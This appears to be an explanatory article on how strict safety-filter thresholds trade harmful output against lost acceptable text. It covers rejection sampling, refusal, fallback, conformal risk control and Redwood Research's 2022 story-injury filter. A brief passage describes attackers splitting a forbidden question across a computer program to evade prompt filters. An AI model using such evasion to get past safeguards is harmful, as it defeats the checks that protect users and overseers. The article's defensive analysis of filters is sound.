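# Conservative filtering thresholds and what they cost in the quality of language model outputs

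## How a filter threshold works and what happens to rejected text

A safety filter is a program that checks what people ask of a language model, or what the model writes in reply, and blocks text that looks harmful. Most such filters are classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to score text. Developers choose a cut-off, and the filter blocks whatever scores above it. A strict cut-off stops nearly all harmful text but also a good deal of acceptable text. How much this reduces the quality of outputs depends partly on the filter's accuracy and, to a surprising degree, on what the system does with a request after the filter blocks text.

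### One prompt, two continuations

In one fiction prompt, the narrator runs across a room, screaming and carrying a baby, and a friend calls out a warning. A language model, here called the *generator*, has to add the next sentence, and each sentence it proposes is a *completion*. It might write that the narrator slowed down and laid the child in its cot, or it might write, "I dropped my baby as I ran." The prompt and the second completion are real, and *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) lists them among the worst mistakes of an early filter. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was training the filter to block every continuation in which somebody gets hurt, but it classed this one as harmless.

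The filter takes the prompt and the completion together and returns a *harm score* between 0 and 1. It blocks the text if the score is above the *threshold*. Suppose the sentence about the cot scores 0.01 and the one about the dropped baby scores 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5 both sentences pass, at 0.05 only the cot sentence passes, and at 0.002 neither does. A lower threshold is therefore stricter. Some writers score safety instead of harm. Shlegeris, for example, describes a threshold of 99%, at which a completion passes only if the classifier rates it at least 99% likely to be safe. This is equivalent to a threshold of 0.01 on the harm scale.

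A *conservative threshold* is a cut-off at a very low harm score. Shlegeris allows a conservative classifier to be confused by many harmless outputs, as long as it never passes a dangerous one and doesn't reject so many safe ones that the quality of the remainder drops substantially. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), which describes the finished version of the project, used cut-offs of about 0.002. Such a cut-off can't be read as a 0.2% chance of injury, because harm scores are often badly calibrated. Shlegeris warned that a nominal 10% chance of injury in Redwood's public demonstration corresponded to a much lower real one. Two filters with the same cut-off may therefore differ widely in strictness, and the only way to compare them is to run them on text that people have already labelled.

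### Counting the errors

Suppose the generator produces 1,000 completions, 20 of them harmful, and a developer tries two thresholds on them. The counts below are made-up round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Completions | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, passed | 931 | 735 |
| Acceptable, blocked | 49 | 245 |
| Harmful, blocked | 16 | 19 |
| Harmful, passed | 4 | 1 |

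The *base rate* is the share of items that are harmful before filtering, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable items that the filter blocks, which is 49 of 980 (5%) at the lenient threshold and 245 of 980 (25%) at the strict one. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful items that get through, which falls from 4 in 20 (20%) at the lenient threshold to 1 in 20 (5%) at the strict one. A worried developer mostly wants to know the *residual harm rate*, the share of delivered outputs that are still harmful. If the system delivers everything that passes, this rate is 4 in 935 (about 0.43%) at the lenient threshold and 1 in 736 (about 0.14%) at the strict one. The strict threshold blocks three more harmful completions than the lenient one, along with 196 more acceptable ones.

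At the strict threshold the filter blocks 264 completions, and 245 of those, or 93%, are acceptable. This share is high because harmful text is scarce, so most of what even a good filter blocks will be harmless. The false positive rate is a different figure, the share of all acceptable completions that the filter blocks. Developers of commercial systems often report the share of all traffic that the filter refuses, which is close to the false positive rate only when nearly all the traffic is harmless.

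Each prompt has its own *acceptance rate*, the probability that the filter passes a completion drawn from the unfiltered generator for that prompt. It may be close to 100% for a breakfast scene and a few per cent for a sword fight. In the sample that Ziegler and colleagues used, the estimates ranged from 1% to 100%. An average such as the 73.6% in the strict column does not show this spread. The spread matters when the system replaces blocked completions with new ones, because every prompt then gets an answer. Completions for difficult prompts, such as sword fights, therefore make up a larger share of what users receive than of the 736 completions that passed at the first attempt.

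In practice, developers usually decide how much loss they will accept and then make the filter as strict as that allows. Ziegler and colleagues chose the lowest cut-off that kept the quality of the filtered text above a set minimum. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues built filters against chemical-weapons questions at the AI company Anthropic. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while false positives stayed under fixed limits.

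### Where the filter stands

A prompt filter runs before the generator has written anything. This saves the computation needed for an answer that nobody will receive, but the filter has to classify the request before there is an answer to check. It would be of little use for the story above, because the prompt is harmless and the injury occurs in one of many possible continuations. Attackers can exploit the same limitation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes prompts that scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program, so that the question appears only once the model has put them together.

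A filter on finished outputs can assess the whole text. Because the user hasn't seen any of it yet, the system can discard a completion without anyone noticing. Filtering this way delays the output. The delay is very short for one sentence of a story, but for a long answer in a chat window, the user would have to wait for the model to finish writing.

Chat services tend to filter outputs while the model is still writing. The output filter that Sharma and colleagues built computes a new score at every token (a word or a fragment of one). The score is an estimate of whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score exceeds the threshold. By then the user may have read half of it. A long answer gives the filter more chances to make a mistake, because a single high score anywhere ends it. To reduce this risk in one of their filters, Cunningham and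 colleagues averaged scores over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one high score would not stop the whole answer. Their system also scores the answer together with its prompt, because an answer in riddles or code words can look harmless by itself.

A system can check flagged text again before deciding whether to block it. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a filter that needed little computing power screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate filter that needed more, and only the second filter could block. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a publicly available prompt filter, describes a similar arrangement in which an application might automatically block text flagged with high confidence as cyber abuse, but send a doubtful flag about regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. A high false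 positive rate at such an early stage uses extra computing time and may cause some delay, but the user loses an answer only if the later check repeats the mistake.

A generator may also refuse a request because its developer trained it to. Anthropic distinguishes these refusals from blocks by a classifier in its billing guide for the model Claude Fable 5. Both the generator and the classifier can cause *over-refusal*, which is declining an acceptable request.

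### Redrawing, refusing and falling back

Once the filter has made its final decision against a piece of text, the system can do one of three things.

The system can use *rejection sampling*, in which the generator keeps writing new completions for the same prompt until one passes the filter. In the baby story, the system would discard the fall and perhaps deliver the cot, and the reader would never know that there had been a first attempt. The number of draws has to be limited, and Ziegler and colleagues set their limit at 100, after which their system delivered nothing. Redrawing only makes sense for outputs, because a filter that has blocked a prompt will block the same prompt again.

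The system can refuse, in which case the user gets a notice instead of an answer, or an answer that breaks off. Anthropic's current guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, tells them to discard any partial text that arrived before a refusal. It also says that Anthropic charges for refusals in categories where the company measures few false positives, even when the model has produced no output.

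A system can also hand a flagged request to a weaker model, which is called a *fallback*. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered; if the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. The weaker model has its own filters and may also refuse. Fallbacks can also vary by subject within one product. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic allows them for requests about offensive hacking techniques but not for questions about biology.

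The same false positive rate affects users differently in each of these systems. Suppose 1,000 people each send a harmless prompt, to which the generator would only ever write harmless completions, and the filter wrongly blocks a quarter of the completions it scores. If the system refuses, 250 people get no answer. If it falls back, those 250 get an answer from the weaker model, which may be just as good for a simple question but much worse for a hard one. If it redraws, about 188 of the 250 replacements pass, and after five draws only about one prompt is still without an answer. The generator does a third more work, but users lose almost nothing if the replacements are as good as the completions they replaced.

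The arithmetic assumes that every draw has the same chance of passing, but the filter's mistakes cluster. If a user asks how a certain toxin acts on the body, every good answer will contain the same alarming vocabulary, so the filter blocks one draw after another until the result is a refusal or an answer vague enough to pass. Redrawing works better for stories, because a scene can continue in many ways and most of them don't need the sentence the filter blocked. The completions with the lowest harm scores might also be the dullest, in which case everybody gets an answer but the answers are worse. The only way to find out whether this happens is to compare the texts.

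Clustered mistakes do more harm with refusals, because the filter rejects the request itself rather than one of many possible answers. A toxicologist whose question triggers the filter today will probably trigger it again tomorrow, while most other users never encounter it. Fallback to a weaker model is also uneven. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered its safeguards on average, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, one of the tests run by independent evaluators. Fallback is still milder than refusal. Anthropic calls it "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which is a vendor's opinion of its own product but is hard to dispute when the weaker model can do the job.

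Published results suggest that false positives do less harm when a system can redraw the rejected text than when it refuses the request. The story filter of Ziegler and colleagues blocked about a quarter of harmless completions, yet raters liked its redrawn output almost as well as unfiltered text. An early filter by Sharma and colleagues, in a system that refused, turned away about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, and they called its refusal rates impractically high. Their later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but Cunningham and colleagues wrote that even this rate, together with the extra computation, had limited the system's practical use. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but judging a false positive rate requires knowing whether it counts completions that the system can replace or requests that it refuses.

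### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the performance, money, time or access that a developer or user gives up to have a safer system instead of an unprotected one. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines it broadly as any additional cost that arises from aligning an AI system, and counts lost performance against an unaligned baseline as one type. A strict filter is a simple test case because it doesn't change the generator, so the same generator with the filter off is the unprotected baseline. By setting the threshold, a single number, the developer chooses how much acceptable text to lose for a given reduction in harm.

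## What probability theory says about the cost of a strict threshold

When a system redraws blocked completions, most of a threshold's drawbacks depend on each prompt's acceptance rate, A. Simple algebra is enough to calculate from A the number of completions the generator has to write, the distance between filtered and unfiltered text, and a limit on how often raters can prefer the unfiltered version.

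### What redrawing does to the generator's text

Suppose the generator has only three ways to continue the baby story. It puts the child in the cot 45% of the time, has the friend open a door 30% of the time, and writes the fall 25% of the time. The filter blocks only the fall, so A is 0.75. The system redraws until it gets one of the other two sentences, and readers see the cot 60% of the time (45/75) and the door 40% of the time (30/75). The cot was one and a half times as likely as the door before filtering, and it still is. In general, if the generator writes completion y with probability p(y), the filtered system delivers it with probability

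q(y) = p(y)/A if the filter accepts y, and 0 otherwise.

Filtering multiplies the probability of every accepted completion by 1/A, where A is the fraction of completions the filter accepts. No completion or group of completions can therefore become more than 1/A times as likely as before. If 3% of the generator's sentences are nonsense and A is 0.75, at most 4% of the delivered sentences are nonsense, even if the filter accepts every nonsense sentence.

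Each draw passes with probability A, so the system needs 1/A draws on average, or 1.33 in the example. A limit on the number of draws matters only for difficult prompts. With a limit of 100, the chance of ending without an answer is (1 − A)^100, which is about 0.6% when A is 0.05 and 37% when A is 0.01.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over text drawn from the filtered system, of the logarithm of the ratio of filtered to unfiltered probability. That ratio is 1/A for every completion the system can deliver, so the divergence is −log A. It is zero if the filter accepts everything and, in natural logarithms, 0.29 if A is 0.75. Ziegler and colleagues trained 25 versions of each classifier, set each version's threshold so that the divergence stayed within 0.5, and kept the version that missed the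 fewest injuries. For a single prompt, a divergence of 0.5 corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 61%.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that no other way of excluding the blocked text stays closer to the generator than redrawing. One alternative is to forbid harmful words while the generator is writing. Suppose the generator begins half its sentences with "He" and half with "She", and nine in ten of the "He" sentences end in an injury, but none of the "She" sentences do. With redrawing, about 9% of delivered sentences begin with "He". If the system instead forbids the harmful word only when it comes up, half the sentences still begin with "He", and all of those "He" sentences have to end in a way that the generator would have chosen one time in ten.

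Redrawing avoids this distortion but wastes computation. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces the waste by recording openings that can't lead to valid text and never drawing them again, which leaves the filtered distribution unchanged. Kim and colleagues instead retrain the generator to produce acceptable text more often and then filter its output. They prove that the retrained generator's divergence from the ideal filtered distribution equals the distortion that remains after filtering plus −log of the new acceptance rate. Training that reduces this divergence therefore limits both the distortion and the number of draws.

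Readers may dislike the filtered text even when the divergence is small, because the filter might remove the sentences that made a story worth reading. A standard automatic measure, *loss per token*, might not reveal the problem. It measures how badly a model predicts a text, averaged over the text's tokens. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) proves that if a sampler accepts every document with probability at least ε, filtering can't raise the loss per token by more than −ln ε divided by the document's length in tokens. For a 100-token text and an ε of 1%, the increase is less than 0.05, however good the rejected text was.

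### From the acceptance rate to the win rate

Raters can compare a filtered completion with an unfiltered one for the same prompt. The win rate, Q, is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the filtered text, with ties counting as half. With probability A, the unfiltered completion is one that the filter would have passed anyway. Both texts then come from the same distribution, so the filtered one wins half the time. With probability 1 − A, the unfiltered completion is one that the filter would have blocked. If w is how often raters prefer an accepted completion to a rejected one, then

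Q = A/2 + (1 − A)w.

Q falls short of 50% by (1 − A)(1/2 − w), so a filter lowers Q substantially only if it rejects a lot of text and raters clearly prefer what it rejects. Q can't fall below A/2, and it equals A/2 only if raters prefer every blocked completion to every accepted one. The last column of the table assumes a milder preference for blocked text, with w at 45%.

| Acceptance rate | Average draws | KL divergence | Lowest possible win rate | Win rate if w = 45% |
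|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 37.5% | 48.8% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.69 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 3.00 | 2.5% | 45.3% |

If the harm score is unrelated to quality, the win rate w is 50% at every threshold. A filter that rejected 95% of completions at random would need 20 draws per answer, but the answers would be as good as before. If the relation is weak, a moderate threshold lowers quality only a little. Suppose harm and quality both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.1, so that riskier completions are slightly better on average. A filter that passes the safest 75% of completions then has a win rate of about 48.8%, and one that passes the safest 5% has a win rate of about 44%.

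Only the relation between harm and quality among completions of the same prompt matters. A filter that redraws keeps the prompt and changes only the next sentence, so its effect on quality doesn't depend on whether readers enjoy prompts about sword fights more than prompts about breakfasts. The preference w can also exceed 50%, for example if violent completions tend to be clumsy, and filtering then improves the text. A developer can't reuse a value of w at a stricter threshold, because the new threshold changes which completions are in each group.

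### Residual harm and difficult prompts

For prompts of a single type, let b be the base rate, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate. The filter passes a share 1 − f of the acceptable completions and a share m of the harmful ones, so

A = (1 − b)(1 − f) + bm, and the residual harm rate is bm/A.

In a hypothetical example, the base rate is 2%, the filter's false positive rate is 25%, its false negative rate is 0.1%, and w is 45%. Out of 100,000 completions, 2,000 are harmful and the filter misses 2 of them, while it passes 73,500 of the 98,000 acceptable ones. The residual harm rate is 2 in 73,502, or about 0.0027%, which makes harmful outputs about 735 times rarer. The system needs an average of 1.36 draws per answer, and the win rate falls by 1.3 points to about 48.7%.

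The same filter is much less safe on a prompt designed to produce harm. If 99% of the completions are harmful, A falls to 0.85%, and about 12% of the completions that pass are harmful, because the system keeps redrawing until the filter passes either one of the few acceptable completions or a harmful one by mistake. With a limit of 100 draws, about 6.7% of such requests end in a harmful output, compared with 0.1% if the system stops after one draw. A developer who expects hostile prompts therefore has a reason to keep the limit low or to refuse such prompts.

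Ordinary prompts also differ in their acceptance rates. Suppose the rate is 0.95 for 90% of prompts and 0.05 for the other 10%. If the system draws one completion for each prompt, the filter rejects 14% of them. If the system redraws until one passes, an easy prompt takes 1.05 draws on average and a difficult one takes 20, for an overall average of 2.95 draws per prompt. The user receives only one of those, so the filter rejects about 66% of all completions. The difficult prompts account for about two thirds of the draws. Ziegler and colleagues found a similar gap in the story experiment, where the filter rejected about 25% of random completions but 50–60% of those drawn during rejection sampling.

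Uneven acceptance can also make a filter look safer than it is. Suppose that in the same mix, 1 in 1,000 completions for difficult prompts is harmful and passes the filter, and no harmful completions for easy prompts pass. Among completions that pass on the first draw, about 1 in 8,600 is harmful. But if the system redraws until a completion passes, every difficult prompt gets an answer, and 1 in 50 of those answers is harmful (0.001/0.05), or 1 in 500 across all prompts. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each test prompt by 1 divided by its estimated acceptance rate. They warned that a few missed failures with large weights could still make their estimate much too low.

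### Putting a price on the two errors

A developer who can say how bad each error is can calculate the threshold. Chow published the rule in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. For a yes-or-no question with c at 0.2, the case that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses, it answers "no" if the probability of "yes" is below 20%, answers "yes" if it is above 80%, and declines in between. A filter that can only deliver or withhold text needs just the lower cut-off. Delivering a completion with harm probability p has an expected cost of p, and withholding it costs c, so the filter should deliver whenever p is below c. If a harmful output is 500 times as bad as a withheld completion, the threshold is 1/500, or 0.002.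 (Charging for a withheld completion only if it was acceptable gives 1/501.)

The rule works only if the scores are true probabilities, which harm scores often aren't. Errors matter a great deal near the cut-off but not far from it, since a filter with a threshold of 0.002 blocks text whether it scores 0.3 or 0.9. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says it is impossible in practice to know such probabilities exactly. At 0.002, a developer would need to label thousands of completions with almost the same score to find a handful of harmful ones.

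With calibrated scores, the threshold also determines how many acceptable completions a developer blocks for each additional harmful one when lowering it slightly. The number is one at a threshold of 0.5 and 499 at 0.002. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which builds on Chow's analysis, describes the same diminishing returns when a decision-maker rejects more cases.

How strict the threshold should be depends on what happens after a rejection. The loss c comes from sending a user away if the system refuses, or from making another attempt, usually a far smaller loss, if it redraws. Suppose a harmful output is as bad as 500 refusals, and a refusal is as bad as 100 extra draws. A system that refuses should then use a threshold of 0.2%. In the worked example above, a replacement takes 1.36 draws, which together are about 0.0027% as bad as a harmful output, and the replacement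 itself has a 0.0027% chance of being harmful. A system that redraws should therefore keep its current completion only if the chance of harm is below about 0.0054%, a threshold about 37 times stricter. As the threshold falls, each replacement takes more draws and may be worse, so the best threshold stays above zero. Redrawing rarely helps with prompts such as the toxin question, so the argument for a stricter threshold doesn't apply to them.

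Refusing every flagged request is also harder to justify when harm is rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a prompt filter catches it but also flags 0.4% of acceptable requests. The filter then raises about 400 false alarms for each harmful request it catches. A higher detection rate can't improve this ratio, because the filter already catches every harmful request. Blocking all the flagged requests makes sense only if stopping the harmful one is worth refusing about 400 acceptable ones.

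A second check helps because harm is much more common among flagged requests than among all requests. The first filter passes on 401 requests, one of them harmful, so the base rate for the second filter is about 250 times higher. With the same 0.4% false positive rate, the second filter leaves fewer than two false alarms for each true one. This calculation assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same medical vocabulary, the second will flag most of the 400 false alarms again.

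### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold without assuming that the scores are calibrated. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) developed the general method, and *CORA* (2026) applies it to a check similar to a harm filter, on the actions of an AI agent that operates a phone. For a text filter, the developer labels n completions and counts how many harmful ones would pass at a given threshold, then adds one to the count, as if the next completion were harmful and would pass, and divides by n + 1. The method selects the most lenient threshold at which the result is no higher than a chosen target. With 9,999 labelled completions and a target of 0.1%, at most nine harmful ones may pass, because (9 + 1)/10,000 is 0.1%.

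The guarantee is that, on average, the chance that the next completion is harmful and passes the filter is no higher than the target. It requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the labelled completions and the next one were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The next completion is then no more likely to be a failure than any of the others, and the extra failure in the count covers the case where it is one.

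Certifying a very low rate takes a lot of labelled text. With n labelled completions, the method can't certify any rate below 1/(n + 1) except by blocking everything. In the worked example, 0.002% of the generator's completions are harmful and pass the filter. To certify that rate, a developer would have to label at least 49,999 completions and find that no harmful ones passed the filter.

The guarantee also covers a different quantity from the residual harm rate. It bounds the harmful completions that pass as a share of everything the generator writes. A stricter threshold can't raise that share, but it can raise the residual harm rate, which is the share of delivered completions that are harmful. If one threshold passes 1,000 completions of which two are harmful, and a stricter one passes 200 of which one is harmful, the residual rate rises from 0.2% to 0.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues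 show that their method can miss its target by almost any margin when the error measure doesn't move steadily in one direction as the threshold changes.

Newer work addresses this problem. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a guarantee for procedures in which adding or removing one labelled example barely changes the risk at the chosen threshold. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the threshold for a sampler that draws from the filtered distribution, much like a system that redraws. It replaces the uneven error curve with an upper envelope that moves in only one direction. The errors in that paper are false factual claims, not harmful content.

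A guarantee that holds on average can also fail for a particular developer. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the average runs over the labelled sample as well as the new item, so a developer with an unrepresentative sample may end up with a filter that exceeds the target error rate. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) is part of a line of work on a stronger guarantee, under which the true error rate meets the target for all but, say, 5% of possible samples. To certify a false negative rate of 0.1%, the average guarantee needs at least 999 harmful examples with no misses, and the stronger one needs about 3,000. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, recommend the stronger guarantee when a single violation is very damaging and enough labelled data exist.

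Some filters give only a verdict and no score, which is common when a developer instructs a general-purpose language model to act as the filter. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) adjust the instructions instead of a threshold. One of their procedures writes a pool of candidate instructions, tests each on held-out attacks, discards those that might miss more than the permitted share, and keeps the one that lets through the largest number of harmless requests. Testing more candidates increases the chance that a bad one survives by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. In tests on four datasets, the selected instructions kept missed attacks within the limit, and they let through more harmless requests when the researchers raised that limit.

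None of these methods makes a poor filter good. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated thresholds to limit false alarms on two collections of harmful exchanges, and the limit held on both. A classifier that one dataset's creators had trained for the task caught close to 100% of the harmful exchanges, while Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught less than 80% in conversations where people had tried to provoke a model.

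*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a benchmark for a filter's rejection rate. If a share μ of outputs is bad and the target share among delivered outputs is α, any filter must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs, which is the amount required if it withholds only bad ones. In the worked example this minimum is about 2%, but the filter withholds 26.5%. Nearly all the rejections therefore occur because the filter can't reliably tell harmful completions from acceptable ones, and a more accurate filter could reach the same residual rate with far fewer rejections.

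Exchangeability fails when the inputs change. Suppose a developer has certified a rate of 0.01%, and then 0.1% of traffic switches to a new kind of harmful request that the filter always misses. The true rate rises to about 0.11%, eleven times the certified figure. A method from Angelopoulos and colleagues can restore the guarantee if the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, but nobody knows this for a kind of request that has just appeared. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in tasks such as answering factual questions, and the thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. These cases were hard because the models' unfiltered error rates were already above the target. A method that adjusted the threshold after each result also missed the target.

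Users who adapt to the filter are a harder problem than drifting traffic, because they test what it lets through and choose their inputs accordingly. Other users can then copy each successful attack. Angelopoulos and colleagues adapt their method to adversaries by scoring each labelled example on the worst result that any permitted alteration could produce. The developer has to specify the permitted alterations in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

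## The story-continuation experiment of 2022

Only an experiment can show how much raters mind losing the text that a filter rejects. Ziegler and colleagues ran one in 2022 with the finished version of the story filter and found that a very strict threshold left the quality of the text almost unchanged. Their models were small even for 2022 and are now out of date, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

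The researchers wanted a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake, and they used injuries to fictional characters as a stand-in for the catastrophic acts that a future AI system might commit. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them and small models can handle the task. They also had to measure output quality because a filter could otherwise succeed by calling everything unsafe, as Ziegler told the podcast host Filan (2022) in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

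### The task and the data

The system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth in which nobody suffered a new injury. The prompts came from an archive of about 300 gigabytes of stories from fanfiction.net. The generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, a publicly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which the researchers had trained further on part of the archive. The filter was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a model for analysing text.

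An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, as did a sentence revealing that an injury in the prompt was worse than it had seemed. The rules in *Redwood Research’s current project* excluded damage to skeletons and robots, and the labellers had to ask what to do about vampires and the Terminator.

People labelled 166,210 snippets for training, each consisting of a prompt and its completion. Injuries are rare in ordinary stories, so the researchers searched for them, for example by picking passages that contained the word "sliced" and a weapon but no food. About 10% of the training snippets contained an injury. If a labeller was unsure, the researchers treated the snippet as injurious, which made the filter more cautious even before they chose a cut-off.

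The researchers trained four filters in this way. The baseline filter learned only from story snippets. For the other three, the researchers replaced some of the snippets with examples meant to fool a filter. The second filter's training data included examples that people had written by hand, the third's added automatic paraphrases, and the fourth's also added rewrites that people had made with the help of software. Each training set had 166,210 examples, so that any difference between the filters would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

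To test the filters, the researchers collected another 100,033 snippets without looking for violent ones. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury, a base rate of 2.4%.

### Choosing the cut-off

Ziegler and colleagues initially wanted people to prefer the filtered completion almost half the time. They therefore decided to use the lowest cut-off for which the 95% confidence interval of this win rate was entirely above 48%. To avoid paying for new ratings at every cut-off, they had raters compare pairs of unfiltered completions once and used the answers to estimate the win rate at any cut-off.

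The rule led to cut-offs between 0.0017 and 0.0021. While they were collecting examples that fooled the filter, the researchers had used a cut-off of 0.05, which is more than 20 times as high. (An appendix to the paper attributes the same cut-offs to the limit of 0.5 on the KL divergence, so it is unclear which of the two rules was decisive.)

The researchers then checked the estimates directly. For each of 5,000 random prompts, raters compared a completion from the filtered system with one from the unfiltered generator. If the filter rejected 100 completions in a row, the filtered system lost the comparison.

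| Training data of the filter | Cut-off | False positive rate | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Win rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story snippets only (baseline) | 0.00174 | 25.5% | 2 | 49.3% (48.6–50.0%) |
| With handwritten examples | 0.00208 | 27.0% | 3 | 49.6% (48.9–50.3%) |
| With paraphrases as well | 0.00174 | 27.8% | 2 | 49.2% (48.5–49.9%) |
| With software-assisted rewrites as well | 0.00180 | 24.5% | 2 | 49.4% (48.7–50.1%) |

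Win rates were close to 50% partly because the researchers had picked cut-offs that kept them above 48%. Even so, the filters could be surprisingly strict and still satisfy this rule. Each rejected about a quarter of all acceptable sentences and missed roughly one injury in a thousand, yet lowered raters' preference for the filtered text by less than one percentage point. With the final filter, and with ties split evenly, the filtered text would win 494 of 1,000 comparisons.

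Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the filters did not significantly degrade quality. This is nearly right, but the interval for the filter with paraphrases ends just below 50%. All four estimates are below 50%, which suggests a small loss.

The win-rate formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how good the rejected completions were. The final filter rejected about 26% of random completions, including the injurious ones. Since the win rate fell only 0.6 points short of 50%, raters must have preferred an accepted completion to a rejected one in about 47.7% of comparisons, or between 45% and 50% given the uncertainty in the win rate. The rejected completions were therefore hardly better than their replacements, and the filter could discard many of them without readers noticing much.

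The generator had to write 2 to 2.5 completions for each one that passed, because the filters rejected 50–60% of its completions during rejection sampling. This was higher than the rate of about 25% for random completions because fights need many more attempts than quiet scenes. The team had originally planned to avoid this extra sampling in a second stage, described in *Redwood Research's current project*, by training a generator to write acceptable sentences at the first attempt, but the 2022 experiment used only the filter.

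### Harmless text that the filters rejected

Many of the wrongly rejected sentences are harmless but follow something alarming. In one prompt, a voice in the wind tells a man he will pay, and the baseline filter rejected the continuation "I will have him." Another filter rejected a sentence about a large red button on the back of a truck after a passage on detecting chemical weapons. All four filters rejected a sentence about a cracked mirror in a scene where the narrator has just pulled something out of a cut in his face.

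Other rejections are easier to understand. In one, a man is about to flee when his foot catches a piece of gravel, and a careful reader might expect him to fall. In another, someone thinks that a woman could have been killed, but nobody is hurt. All four filters shared most of the false positives, so using one filter to double-check another would have recovered few of them.

For a few prompts, the filter accepted nothing at all. Ziegler and colleagues list 29 such cases from the quality comparison, 13 of them for the final filter. Some of the prompts leave little room for a safe continuation, such as one that ends with tens of thousands of volts passing through a character's body. Others look innocent:

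- a recipe for a magic potion with daisy roots and unicorn hair
- an encyclopedia-style note on eye colour, which mentions disease and injury as possible causes of a difference between the eyes
- a man hit by a red paintball
- an angler who feels a tug on his line

Animals counted as possible victims, and the obvious next event in the angler's story is that he catches the fish, so that case is less odd than it seems. The potion and eye-colour cases are plain mistakes. Prompts without any accepted completion had only a small effect on the average. If each filter was tested on all 5,000 prompts, the 13 lost comparisons lowered the final filter's win rate by about 0.13 points, roughly a fifth of its shortfall.

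### How rare the injuries became

Without a filter, about 2.4% of completions contained an injury. The researchers estimated that this fell to 0.0030% of delivered completions with the baseline filter and 0.0022% with the final filter. Their estimates for the other two filters were 0.0049% and 0.0034%. The filters thus made injuries about 500 to 1,100 times rarer.

The researchers calculated these figures for all four filters from one test set of 100,000 unfiltered snippets. They had already paid for two labels on each snippet, and labelling the filtered systems' output would have required a new set of labels for each filter. Ziegler told Filan that the team later realised the plain share of misses in this test set was the wrong measure. They corrected it with the weights from the previous section, and estimated each prompt's acceptance rate from 100 extra completions.

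The estimates are very uncertain because they depend on so few misses. The 95% interval is 0 to 0.0070% for the baseline filter and 0 to 0.0056% for the final filter. Even the upper end for the final filter is more than 400 times lower than the original rate, but Ziegler and colleagues thought the intervals were probably too narrow. A rough calculation supports this. The weights of the snippets that pass add up to about 100,000, the size of the test set. A missed injury from a prompt with an acceptance rate of 1% has a weight of 100, so just one would raise the estimate to about 0.1%, more than 30 times the baseline filter's figure. A test set can easily contain no such miss by chance.

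The labels are another source of uncertainty. Two labellers disagreed about 391 of the test snippets, over a hundred times the number of injuries any filter missed. A third person settled those cases, but an injury that both labellers and the filter overlooked would not appear in the results.

The misses were mild. Only four different ones appeared across all the filters, and the researchers judged just one clearly injurious, a line that mentions a new character who has died. The two that got past the final filter are borderline. In one, someone says a character didn't look so good the last time they met, which could mean he was injured or merely drunk. The other refers to a past life, which implies that somebody once died.

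### An easy test of quality

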